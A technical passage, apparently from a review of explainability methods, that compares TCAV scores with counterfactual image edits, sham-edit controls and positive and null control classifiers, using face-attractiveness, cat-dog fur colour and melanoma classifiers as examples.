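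Adding makeup has a larger estimated effect when the graph lets other concepts change with it. For young women without makeup whom the network classified as unattractive, adding makeup changed the prediction with probability 0.353 when the other concepts stayed fixed, and 0.410 when the nose and eyebrows could change too. Much of the difference probably comes from the nose, since making the nose pointy alone changes the prediction for 35% of the young women to whom that change applies. The second probability ranges from 0.401 to 0.442 across all sets of rules that fit the graph and the data, so it is higher than 0.353 whichever rules are chosen.

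Which figure is better depends on the arrows in the causal graph. If makeup and pointy noses merely occur together in celebrity photographs, 0.353 is the better figure. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong graph by reversing all the arrows in a model of coloured digits. Their causal method then did about as badly as the worse of two methods that use no causal directions.

Bjøru and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for women classified as unattractive. The probabilities of sufficiency are for the young women in that group.

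| Concept | Sufficiency of adding it | Sufficiency of removing it | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.995 |
| Pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.660 |
| Smiling | 0.242 | 0.000 | 0.642 |
| Big nose | 0.000 | 0.574 | 0.314 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 0.139 | – | 0.256 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 0.177 | 0.000 | 0.182 |

Spearman's correlation between the TCAV scores and the probabilities for adding each concept is 0.09, so the two rankings are practically unrelated. Arched eyebrows account for most of the disagreement because they rank first by TCAV and second to last by sufficiency. Without them the correlation is 0.6, but two unrelated rankings of five concepts would have a correlation at least that high about one time in six. For men, the corresponding correlations are −0.03 and 0.7.

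The figures 0.995 and 0.034 could both be right if arching the eyebrows raised the output slightly in nearly every face but rarely by enough to change the decision. However, removing arched eyebrows changed more predictions to "attractive" than adding them did, which makes this explanation harder to believe. The figures for adding and removing come from different women, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Bushy eyebrows show the opposite conflict, since they count against attractiveness by their TCAV score and in favour of it by their sufficiency figures.

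Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picks up concepts correlated with arched eyebrows. Makeup is a good candidate, since it is associated with arched eyebrows in their graph and has a large effect of its own, but they didn't test this.

Their reference has weaknesses too. Like EncDec-CaCE, it compares the prediction for the original photograph with the prediction for a redrawn one. It also counts changes in only one direction, so random changes can't cancel out. When Dash and colleagues tested another classifier of attractiveness on CelebA, brightening the photographs changed 19% of its labels, about as many as giving people brown hair and pale skin did. But the changes from brightening were split equally between the two directions, while 94% of those from brown hair and pale skin were towards "attractive". Dash and colleagues therefore subtract the changes in one direction from those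 in the other, which gives −0.001 for brightness and 0.164 for brown hair and pale skin. Counting only the changes towards "attractive" would have made brightness look important.

The result for the five o'clock shadow is doubtful for another reason. There is no figure for removing the shadow from women, presumably because none of the women had one, so StarGAN had few or no examples of how it looks on a woman's face.

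Bjøru and colleagues checked the separation of concepts only by looking at the generated faces. They warn that a generator trained on the same data as the classifier may merge a named concept with an unnamed one. The low figure for arched eyebrows could be the result of a generator that barely altered the eyebrows. Merging could hardly explain it, because a generator that added makeup along with the arch would have changed more predictions to "attractive".

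## Estimating effects by editing real images

Goyal and colleagues had to train a generator on labelled photographs before they could change a concept. A text-guided image editor needs only a photograph and an instruction, such as "change the fur color to black", because it is already trained on a wide range of pictures. Researchers can therefore use it to test concepts that have no labels. But it gives them less control over what stays the same because, unlike a conditional generator, it has no known list of labels that it holds fixed.

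### How an editor follows an instruction

Most of these editors are diffusion models. They learn to predict the noise in noisy images, which lets them make a picture by removing noise step by step. An editor also receives the original photograph and the instruction at each step. InstructPix2Pix, for example, learned from before-and-after pairs of pictures made by another image model.

The guidance scale controls how strongly the instruction affects the result, as the weight ω does for labels in other diffusion models. At 0 the instruction has no effect, and above 1 the editor exaggerates its effect. Repeating the edit with a slightly higher scale each time gives a series of pictures in which, for example, a dog's fur gradually darkens.

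In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) use such a series to measure how much a property of one image affects a classifier. In their main example, they raise the scale from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gives 92 versions of one photograph. Their editor also has a scale for similarity to the original photograph, which they keep fixed because it mainly affects how early in the series the prediction changes.

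### The expected property gradient magnitude

Their score is the average steepness of the classifier's output along the series:

E[|∇_X F|] = (1/n) Σ |∇_x F(I_x)|

Here I_x is version x of the image, F is the classifier's output and n is the number of versions. Nobody can differentiate a network with respect to fur colour, so Penzel and Denzler estimate each gradient from neighbouring versions, a method known as finite differences. For a version in the middle of the series, the estimate is

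∇_x F(I_x) ≈ [F(I_{x+1}) − F(I_{x−1})] / 2

At either end, it is the difference from the only neighbour. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step.

The gradual series matters when a response rises and then falls. In Penzel and Denzler's example, a young person's brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier's probability of "old" may rise as the hair greys but fall again at white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. Suppose the probability over five versions is 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The first and last values are equal, so comparing only those two would show no effect of hair colour. The gradients estimated from all five versions are 0.20, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.20, and their average absolute value is 0.18.

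Penzel and Denzler measured such a response by rotating toy animals on a turntable in front of a camera. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, matched the toys to their correct names best when the toys stood sideways and worst when they faced towards or away from the camera. Comparing only the front and back views would have missed most of this variation.

For a concept with two values, the score reduces to |F(I₁) − F(I₀)|, the size of the individual effect. The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* shows that the score's average over images has the same size as CaCE if the concept moves the output in the same direction in every image. Otherwise the two differ, because opposite effects cancel in CaCE but not in the score. Because the score is unsigned, it cannot confirm the direction that TCAV reports.

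When there are many small steps, the score is approximately the total change in the output, counting both increases and decreases, divided by the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the score, so scores are comparable only between series with the same number of steps. Random fluctuations in the output also count toward the total change.

To tell a systematic response from noise, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs into a random order 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. They call the original score significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores are as extreme. The original score is unusually low when the output changes smoothly, because shuffling puts very different values next to each other, and it may be unusually high when the output zigzags.

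A significant result shows that the order of the images matters, but it does not show that the effect is large or that the named property causes it. If the editor gradually blurs the background while darkening the fur, a classifier that responds only to blur will also produce a significant result.

### Cats, dogs and fur colour

To test the score on a known bias, Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs. They trained one on all the training photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only dark dogs and light cats. They then edited a photograph of a light-furred dog, darkening the fur in 92 steps and the background in a separate series.

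| Training photographs | Accuracy, dark cats and light dogs | Accuracy, dark dogs and light cats | Fur score, one dog | Background score, same dog | Fur edit flips prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | 89.2% | .0099 | .00060 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 93.9% | 45.8% | .0109 | .00006 | yes |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 48.5% | 92.8% | .0110 | .00013 | yes |

The accuracies are strong evidence that the two biased classifiers rely on fur colour. But their fur scores are only about a tenth higher than the unbiased classifier's. All six scores in the table are significant, including those for the background, so the shuffle test does not separate the classifiers either, and only the flips do.

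The length of the series may explain this. One full move from "dog" to "cat" changes the output by 1, which gives a score of about 0.011 over 92 versions, almost exactly what the biased classifiers scored. The unbiased classifier's score implies that its output changed by about 0.9 in total, yet the output never crossed 0.5. A steady rise could account for at most 0.5, so the output must have moved both up and down. The score counts all of this movement, whether it comes from a real response to fur colour or from irregularities in the editing.

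One photograph was also a poor basis for comparing classifiers. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur in all the test photographs of dark cats, the average scores were .0015 for the unbiased classifier and .0047 and .0031 for the two biased ones. For the other combinations of animal and colour, the biased classifiers scored between two and a half and about four times as high as the unbiased one.

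A score for one image is more useful for comparing properties within a classifier. Fur scored at least 16 times higher than background in all three classifiers. This comparison still depends on how much each edit changes the picture, since one step of guidance may darken fur far more than background. For detecting bias, the plotted outputs are more informative than the score because they show the direction of the change, any flip in the prediction, and how much of the movement is fluctuation.

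Penzel and Denzler also tested how well the score predicts whether an edit will change the classifier's output. With the best threshold, it was right for 82–86% of the cat and dog images. Six methods that attribute predictions to pixels were right for 57–68% on the biased classifiers. The score has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it is calculated from the outputs on the edited images, so it already contains most of the information needed to tell whether the output changed.

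The score separated classifiers much better when the edit was simpler. Some photographs of harmless moles contain coloured patches, and a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended patches into ten photographs of melanoma, without using an editor. For a ResNet18, the score was .00531 after training on photographs with patches and .00061 after training without them. For the three other network designs, the score was at least 13 times as high after training with patches as without. The clearer separation may be partly because adding a patch changes little else in the picture.

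The measured effect can also change during training. For one young face, greying the hair had an effect on a DenseNet121 that rose and fell sharply from one pass through the training data to the next, although the network classified the unedited face correctly throughout. A reference effect and the TCAV score it is meant to check should therefore come from the same saved copy of the network.

### Removing concepts from class images

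Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, edited a much wider range of concepts. They paired each of 41 textures, materials and objects with a class from ImageNet, such as "striped" with zebra and "steeple" with church. They then instructed OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept from 50 photographs of the class while otherwise keeping each picture as similar as possible. For four classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt), they recorded two quantities:

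fall in probability = P(class) for the original − P(class) for the edited image

change in score = importance score on the originals − importance score on the edited images

The importance score here is Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that estimates how much a concept contributes to the class output, not just the share of images in which it raises that output. The Spearman correlation between the change in score and the fall in probability was 0.656, so larger changes tended to go with larger falls. The relationship is loose, however. A curve fitted to the data predicts the fall in probability with a root-mean-square error of 0.24, and most of the changes in score are close to zero.

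The correlation pools all the concepts and classifiers, and Astolfi and colleagues do not break it down by classifier or by type of concept. The relationship could therefore be stronger for textures than for objects, or one of the four classifiers could account for most of it. The paper also gives no equivalent figure for ordinary TCAV.

More importantly, the correlation does not test whether the original score was right. For example, "rodent", which they paired with leopard, had an average TCAV score of 0.78, although photographs of leopards presumably contain few rodents. If a picture has no rodent to remove, the editor should leave it more or less as it was, so the score and the probability should both barely change. Comparing the two changes would count this as agreement, but comparing the original score with the effect of removal would count it as a false alarm.

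The scores for two other concepts suggest that the direct comparison would find real disagreements. For dalmatians, "spotted" had an average TCAV score of 0.94 and "dotted" had 0.17. Removing a dalmatian's dots should produce much the same picture as removing its spots, and therefore have much the same effect. If the dalmatian probability clearly falls, the score for "dotted" indicates the wrong direction of influence. The example images for "dotted" may show a different kind of pattern from a dog's coat, but few people who read the score would expect the choice of word to matter so much.

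Bad edits could also produce some of the correlation. An edit that ruins the picture may lower both the class probability and every concept's contribution to it. The risk is greatest for concepts that largely define the class, such as the pattern of a honeycomb or the stone in a stone wall, because the object is no longer recognisable as a member of the class without them.

Astolfi and colleagues mainly studied whether generated pictures can replace real ones as examples of a concept. They used the correlation to check the editor, and took a positive value as a sign that the removals had worked. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it assumes that Visual-TCAV responds correctly to removal, so the same correlation cannot also be used as evidence for Visual-TCAV.

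Their measurements would allow a direct test that compares, for each classifier, the concepts' ranking by original score with their ranking by fall in probability. Ranking concepts within a class would be less informative, because no class has more than four.

### Checking the edits

An edited image is a usable counterfactual only if the edit removes the concept and changes nothing that should have stayed the same. The classifier must also not react to the editing itself.

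Penzel and Denzler's attempts to darken or brighten backgrounds failed on the first two counts. In one photograph, the animal changed but the background barely did. In another, the background changed as requested, but a different animal appeared in front of it. For the wider tests, they stopped using the editor and instead darkened or brightened the pixels near the edges of the picture with a simple formula. Even then, the unbiased classifier misclassified some dogs as cats, possibly because the formula also altered the animals.

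Newer editors have similar faults. Maps of pixel differences in *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) show that Qwen-Image-Edit changed a fox and a woman's appearance when the instruction was about something else.

Automatic filters can remove many bad edits. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses Qwen-Image-Edit to remove single objects from photographs. The filters reject an edit if more than 20% of the pixels change, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the named object. About 36% of the candidates from one dataset and 41% from another passed all the filters. People then judged a sample of 60 pairs, and the right object was gone in 93% of their judgments.

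These limits suit small objects. Taking the stripes off a zebra that fills the frame would alter far more than 20% of the pixels, so the limits would reject a good edit. Filters based on area also miss unwanted changes inside the target. *DLEBench* (2026), a test of image editors, gives the example of a T-shirt that becomes a hoodie when the instruction was only to change its colour. *GEditBench v2* (2026) has its judges look outside the target for shifts in colour and lighting, which can be faint but cover the whole picture.

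The people or programs that check the edits need testing too. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) includes unedited, re-saved images among the 180 its raters see, to measure how often they report a change that isn't there. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tests an automatic checker on ten computer-drawn scenes in which every requested object changes colour and nothing else changes. The checker correctly counted zero unintended changes in every scene.

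Filtering also changes which images the average describes. If a filter tends to reject the good edits that move the output most, the estimated effect will be too small even if every remaining edit is perfect. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, names this as a limitation of a guarantee for networks tested on filtered edits. The guarantee does allow for bad edits that the filter lets through. An audit of a sample of the accepted edits estimates how many are bad, and this limits how often the good ones change the network's prediction:

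rate among good edits ≤ rate among accepted edits / (1 − share of accepted edits that are bad)

Suppose that 10% of accepted edits change the prediction, and an audit shows that at most 20% of all accepted edits are bad. The rate among good edits is then at most 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%, which rules out a large effect. But the bad edits could account for every change, so the audit doesn't establish that there is any effect at all.

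### A sham edit as a control

In a sham edit, the researcher runs the photograph through the same editor at the same settings, but with an instruction that leaves the concept in place. Surgeons sometimes test an operation in a similar way, by comparing it with a sham operation in which the patient gets the anaesthetic and the incision but not the treatment.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* includes such a control, in which the editor must preserve the picture instead of removing an object. Removing an object shifted the models' answer probabilities more than this control did, so editing alone does not explain the whole shift. Editing may still account for some of it, because random disturbances do not cancel out in an unsigned measure.

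With a sham, the estimated effect of a concept on the logit becomes

effect = average of [f(sham edit) − f(edit that removes the concept)]

The comparison leaves out the original photograph, much as Dash and colleagues do when they compare a counterfactual with a reconstruction. Suppose a classifier gives 50 zebra photographs an average zebra logit of 9.0, and a researcher wants to know whether it uses stripes and grass. The sham edit for stripes repaints the coat with stripes, and the sham edit for grass repaints the grass as grass.

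| Concept | Original | After sham | After removal | Fall from original | Fall from sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 9.0 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Grass | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Without the shams, grass would seem to have over a third of the effect of stripes, but comparing removal with the shams puts its effect at 0.1. If the difference between sham and removal has a standard deviation of 0.7 across photographs, the standard error over 50 photographs is about 0.1. The 95% interval then runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so the data are compatible with grass having no effect.

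The sham edit has to disturb the picture about as much as the real edit. An editor instructed to change nothing may do almost nothing, so the control would understate the damage from editing. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore runs its sham through the same editing process on the same region of the image, but preserves the cue under test. Alavi similarly recommends comparing a new type of background with another background of the original type, because any large edit tends to move the output on images that a network classifies with unusually high or low confidence. Photographs of a class that the network recognises well are mostly classified with high confidence, so damage from editing will usually lower the class output and could be mistaken for the effect of a useful concept.

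Sham edits can also be run alongside a gradual series of edits. If Penzel and Denzler had also repainted the light dog's fur in the same light shade at all 92 settings, they could have measured how much of the change in the unbiased classifier's output came from the editor.

A sham edit does not control for unintended changes that occur only in the real edit. For example, repainting brown hair as brown will not reproduce makeup that the editor adds when it makes hair blonde. The best way to check a suspected change like this is probably a separate edit that adds the makeup and leaves the hair alone. If that edit barely changes the model's output, makeup is unlikely to explain much of the estimated effect of blonde hair.

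## Testing the reference on classifiers with known targets

A sham edit shows how much of an apparent effect comes from the editing itself, but not whether the method would detect a concept that a classifier does rely on. To test that, researchers need classifiers that they already know rely on a particular concept. Rahman and colleagues trained 30 such positive controls, each to detect one skin-lesion concept, and used them to test their method for auditing melanoma classifiers. This is harder than Goyal and colleagues' tests with a class label and a dummy concept, because the method has to pick out one concept from seven that often occur together.

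### A generator with seven knobs

The concepts come from the 7-point checklist of structures that dermatologists look for in magnified photographs of moles. They are pigment network (a net of brown lines), blue-whitish veil, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (pale or scar-like areas where part of a lesion has faded).

Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model on photographs from ISIC 2020, a public collection of 33,126 skin images that includes 584 melanomas. They took the concept labels from a "labelling model" trained on a smaller collection with expert labels. To assess the generated images, they used a separate "checking model" trained on the same expert labels, because the labelling model had supplied the labels for training the diffusion model.

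The generator takes each concept value as a separate input, which they call a knob. To measure a concept's effect, they move its knob from 0 to 1 while holding the random noise, the target colour and the other six concepts fixed, and record the change in the melanoma logit. They repeat this sweep 64 times with concept values taken from benign images and 64 times with values from melanomas, and average the results. They also run sweeps from two artificial combinations of concept values, one typical of melanoma and one typical of benign lesions. The images from these sweeps look less realistic, so their results count only towards the pass rules for the controls.

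### The colour fault

Before measuring any effects, Rahman and colleagues compared the average colours of generated and real images and drew a boundary around 99% of the real ones. In their test sets, 78.5–84.8% of the generated images fell outside this boundary, compared with 2.4% of real melanoma images and 0.6% of real benign ones.

The fault came from the noise the generator starts with. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (Everaert, Fitsios et al., 2023) explains how this happens. Even the noisiest images a diffusion model trains on usually keep a faint trace of the original picture. The trace is hard to detect in a single pixel, but averaging over the whole image cancels most of the noise. With 128 × 128 pixels, the noise in the average is 128 times smaller than in one pixel. The model therefore learns to infer the picture's average colour from the average of the noisy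 image. When it later starts from pure noise, there is no trace, so the average of the noise determines the colour instead.

In the melanoma generator, the average red, green and blue values of the start noise accounted for 90% of the variation in the final colour. This also made a repair possible. Rahman and colleagues fitted the equation

colour = W · m + b

where m contains the three averages of the noise, and W and b are constants estimated from pilot images. For each new image they drew a target colour from the distribution of real colours, solved for m, and shifted the noise to those averages while keeping its spatial pattern. Outliers fell to 6.6–13.3%, below the limit of 20% that they had set in advance, and the generator needed no retraining.

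The repair matters because melanoma classifiers respond to colour. Changing only the target colour moved the logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, as much as changing some concepts did. Holding the target colour constant during a sweep does not completely remove this influence, since a knob that darkens the lesion also darkens the whole picture.

### Whether each knob changes its own concept

Rahman and colleagues call a knob target-dominant if it raises the checking model's output for its own concept more than any other knob does. The knobs for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures were target-dominant from all four starting points. Those for veil, streaks, and dots and globules were not.

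This test is lenient because a knob can pass it and still change other concepts more than its own. The pigmentation knob raised the pigmentation output by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised veil by 7.2 and streaks by 3.2. Veil is very rare in these photographs, so a standard deviation of veil may be a small change. The knob for regression structures raised veil by 2.2 standard deviations, and the vascular knob lowered pigment network by 1.1. A knob's measured effect therefore includes the effects of the other concepts it changes.

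Rahman and colleagues do not establish the cause of this cross-talk. They applied a single guidance weight of 3.5 to all seven concepts together, which can strengthen concepts that should stay fixed. When Xia and colleagues changed the sex label in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance shifted a measure of the other attributes by 10.7 points, compared with 0.6 when the changed and fixed attributes had separate weights. However, both ends of a melanoma sweep use the same guidance, so some of this distortion should cancel when one end is subtracted from the other. Correlations among the concepts in the training images are at least as likely a cause.

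### Why the first positive controls failed

Rahman and colleagues trained two positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for blue-whitish veil. Each was trained to separate images in the top quarter of its concept's labels from those in the bottom quarter. Before the first audit, they wrote a pass rule into their code. A control passes if the knob for its target has the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points.

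The pigmentation control passed from all four starting points, but the veil control failed from all four, so the audit was not valid by its own rule.

The veil control was a poor test because hardly any image in the collection has a veil. The median veil label was 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 41 of the 33,126 images reached 0.5. Most of the top quarter therefore had no veil either. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and, in the opposite direction, by 1.12 in pigment network.

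Learning the other concepts would have helped a network trained to separate these groups. In the audit, the vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised the network's logit by 4.9, and the veil knob raised it by 1.2. The audit's description of the control was probably correct, but the veil knob did not work well enough for a clear test.

### Matched pairs

Rahman and colleagues fixed this by pairing the training images. They matched each image that had a high value of the target concept with the low-value image most similar to it on the other six labels. Both images had to have the same diagnosis, and pairs that still differed too much on the other labels were discarded. The remaining pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.158 in any other. A network trained on these pairs gains little from using the other six concepts.

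They did this for the four target-dominant concepts, training four controls for each, three ResNet-50 networks and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). All 16 controls passed, and the target knob raised their logits by 3.1 to 8.8.

The four controls for each concept share the same training pairs, so the 16 successes are not independent. Rahman and colleagues treat the concept as the unit, which gives four successes out of four. The results for regression structures were also close. Three of that concept's four controls failed from one starting point, where the vascular knob had a slightly larger effect than the target knob.

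Agreement between the generator and the controls could also hide labelling errors, because the same labelling model supplied the labels for both. If that model mistook fine hairs for blood vessels, the generator's "vascular" knob would draw hairs, the "vascular" control would detect hairs, and the two would agree despite the error.

Rahman and colleagues therefore built new pairs with labels from the checking model. They could not test the regression structures concept because it gave only 37 training pairs, below their minimum of 50. All 12 controls for the other three concepts passed, from all four starting points. When they measured each set of pairs with the other model's labels, some of the concepts meant to be balanced differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations. But the imbalances differed between the two sets, so an imbalance is less likely to explain both results.

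The two models could still share errors, because both learned from the same expert-labelled images. On 200 images with expert labels from another hospital, the checking model distinguished atypical from typical pigment networks with an AUC of 0.58, little better than guessing. Success on the pigment-network controls may therefore mean that the audit detects pigment networks in general, not specifically the atypical kind that suggests melanoma.

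### How TCAV and linear regression did

Rahman and colleagues ran three other methods on the controls. The first was their own version of TCAV, and the second was the Captum library's version with its default settings. The third was a linear regression, fitted on 969 real test images, that predicted each classifier's logit from the checking model's seven outputs and the image's average colour.

| Method | Controls with labelling model's labels | Controls with checking model's labels | Agreement between retrained classifiers |
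|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, own version | 11 of 16 | not tested | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0.21 |
| Linear regression | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 (circular) | 0.98 |

*Agreement is the average Spearman correlation between the concept profiles of networks that differ only in their random seed.*

Their own TCAV passed a control if, in at least six of eight combinations of layer, concept images and class images, the target had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from those of random CAVs. It passed 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls and none of the four ViT controls. If success on a concept requires passing at least three of its four controls, TCAV succeeded on three of the four concepts, which is closer to the audit's result than 11 controls against 16 suggests.

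The ViT failures may be due more to this implementation than to TCAV in general. The standard ViT classifies an image from a single summary position in its last layer, but Rahman and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions before computing the CAV. At that layer, their CAV may mostly describe activations that the classifier does not use.

The Captum result comes from only three controls and one layer per network. In ResNet-50, each score at that layer can only be 0 or 1. Version 0.9.0 of the library also reported CAV accuracies of about 0.5 even when a CAV separated its examples perfectly, which would have made problems hard to notice. This fault did not affect the CAVs or the TCAV scores, and Captum's current code corrects the accuracy figure.

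TCAV did pass the confounded veil control. Rahman and colleagues chose its veil examples using the same labels they used to train the control. Those examples presumably also had more visible vessels and less pigment network than the random images, so the CAV and the control learned much the same mixture of features. The audit failed because it identified that mixture, while TCAV passed because it labeled the mixture with the expected name.

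The result for linear regression also needs careful interpretation. On the controls labeled by the checking model, its success is circular, because the regression predicts the logit from that model's outputs, which also defined the labels. Its 16 successes on the other controls are more informative, but Rahman and colleagues point out that matched controls cannot expose its main weakness. Matching removes most of the correlation between the target and the other measured concepts from the training pairs, so training does little to make the network learn anything that merely accompanies the target.

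An ordinary melanoma classifier learns from images in which the concepts occur together, and regression can then attribute the classifier's output to the wrong one. Suppose a classifier's logit equals the amount of pigmentation and ignores veil, and both concepts have a standard deviation of 1. The concept model measures veil exactly but measures pigmentation with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1. If the two concepts are uncorrelated, regression gives pigmentation a coefficient of 0.71 per standard deviation and veil a coefficient of 0. If their correlation is 0.8, pigmentation gets 0.37 and veil gets 0.59, because veil now provides information about pigmentation that the concept model's noisy measurement misses.

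The 16 successes give the reference some support, because the regression used ordinary test images, where the concepts are still correlated. But each control depends mainly on one concept, which is the easiest case. The high agreement between retrained classifiers also doesn't rule out confounding.

### What happens when there is nothing to find

A method that always reported pigmentation would pass every pigmentation control. Rahman and colleagues therefore also trained 18 null classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes an earlier version of this test by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in which explanations of a network trained on shuffled labels should differ from those of a properly trained one.

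The null classifiers had learned nothing useful about melanoma, but their outputs still varied with the generated images because the classifiers started as networks trained on everyday photographs. Of their knob effects, 13% were positive and statistically significant. Eleven of the 18 classifiers responded most strongly to the pigmentation knob, compared with the two or three expected if one of the seven knobs were picked at random for each. Under the pass rule for controls, four would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

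These responses are real properties of the networks, so a significance test within one classifier cannot exclude them. Sixty-four sweeps can show that a network responds to pigmentation, but showing that it responds more than a network trained on random labels requires comparing the networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out such a comparison. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis of the time reported emotion-related activity in a dead fish. If B is the number of null models, then

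p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

With 18 null classifiers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053. Even an effect larger than all 18 null effects therefore cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, so Rahman and colleagues report percentiles instead.

They also found a statistic that separates the controls from the null classifiers much better than the ranking of knobs:

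standardised margin = (effect of target knob − largest effect of any other knob) / standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images

The subtraction corrects for networks that respond to everything, and the division for differences in the scale of their logits. For example, the target knob raised the logits of three pigmentation controls by only 0.3 to 0.9, but their logits varied so little that the margins were 0.63 to 0.99.

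All eight pigment-network controls, all eight vascular controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls had larger margins than any null classifier scored for the same target. The four controls for regression structures had margins between −0.06 and 0.04, so they had barely passed the ranking rule. Rahman and colleagues devised the margin after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new controls.

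TCAV was tested on only one null classifier. That classifier's largest TCAV effect was 83% of the typical largest effect for the melanoma classifiers, which suggests that a large TCAV effect is weak evidence by itself.

Null classifiers cannot replace positive controls, because a method that never reports anything would pass every null test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a less extreme case, a test that names a language model's features by the words on which they are most active. The test rejected all 16 meaningless features the researchers gave it. But when they removed features it had accepted, removal had the expected specific effect on predicting the named word for only 45% of those they could evaluate.

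### Pigmentation and blood vessels in melanoma classifiers

After testing the method, Rahman and colleagues could interpret the effects in real melanoma classifiers. They started with six trained on ISIC 2020, then added nine retrained with new seeds and six trained on another dataset, HAM10000.

| Knob | Logit effect, six ISIC 2020 classifiers | Logit effect, six HAM10000 classifiers | Scaled effect, ISIC 2020 | 95th percentile of null classifiers |
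|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | +4.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | +0.53 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Vascular structures | +0.29 | −1.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

*Scaled effects are logit effects divided by the standard deviation of each classifier's logits on real images.*

The pigmentation result is the most secure. The knob raised the melanoma logit by an average of 3.12 across the 15 ISIC 2020 classifiers, enough to raise a melanoma probability from 5% to 54%, and the effect was clearly positive in every classifier. The scaled effect is about four times the average for the null classifiers, but only slightly above their 95th percentile.

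An independent study with a different method supports it. For each of five dermatology classifiers, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, generated pairs of images, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists then noted how the images in each pair differed, without knowing which label each had received. For all five classifiers, they noted darker pigmentation more often than any other difference.

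It is less clear how much of the response is to pigmentation itself. Using the generated images, Rahman and colleagues regressed the change in logit on the changes in the seven concepts and in average colour. In the first six classifiers, the change in pigmentation accounted for 0.38 to 1.38 logits of the knob's effect, and the change in colour for about the same. Veil accounted for only 0.09 to 0.50, even though the knob changed it so much. A darker lesion necessarily darkens the picture, so some of the colour effect is arguably due to pigmentation, but a classifier that responded to dim lighting could also produce it. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a university article about the dermatologists' study, DeGrave mentions that darker images influenced one of those five classifiers.

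On average, the vascular knob barely changed the ISIC 2020 classifiers' outputs. This seemed to contradict the linear regression on real images, where vascular structures had the largest coefficient for all six classifiers. Cross-talk explains part of the disagreement, because the knob also reduced other concepts. In the same breakdown, the added vessels raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, while those reductions lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. From the total alone, most of these classifiers would have appeared not to use blood vessels.

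The breakdown identified the target in 26 of the 28 matched controls, although the test was partly circular for 12 of these. However, it explained only 10–29% of the variation in the melanoma classifiers' responses, so other changes in the images could also matter. The vascular contribution was negative in the HAM10000 classifiers, which may therefore have learned something different about vessels.

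The disagreement about regression structures remains unexplained. The audit gave a clearly positive effect on the ISIC 2020 classifiers, but the linear regression gave a negative coefficient for all six. The breakdown identified the target in only two of the four controls, and the effect largely disappeared in the HAM10000 classifiers. Given the narrow margins of these controls, using this effect as a reference for TCAV would be unwise.

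### The limits of the study

Rahman and colleagues stress that they know what each control was trained to detect, but not how it does so. A network trained to detect vessels might use the redness that accompanies them, and matching on seven concepts cannot rule out that a network uses a concept outside those seven. No dermatologist checked whether the changes in the generated images look like the named structures.

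The images are also small, and the classifiers separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions poorly, with AUCs of 0.629 to 0.677, so the classifiers may respond differently to patients' photographs. All the effects come from a single generator trained on ISIC 2020. The HAM10000 results therefore show that a finding holds for another set of classifiers, but not that it would hold with another generator.

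Rahman and colleagues introduced matched controls only after the first controls had failed. They set each later pass rule before the run it applied to, but did not register the rules with an outside body.

### A sequence of checks

Another audit could follow the same sequence, with a few changes that the study's problems suggest:

1. Compare generated images with real ones before changing any concept, including simple properties such as average colour, and correct the faults.
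2. Measure how much each knob changes every concept, using a model that did not label the generator's training images. Exclude knobs that fail to change their own concept most, and report what the others change as well.
3. Write down the rules for passing before running the tests.
4. Train positive controls on pairs of images that differ in one concept and match on the rest. Check the balance with a second set of labels.
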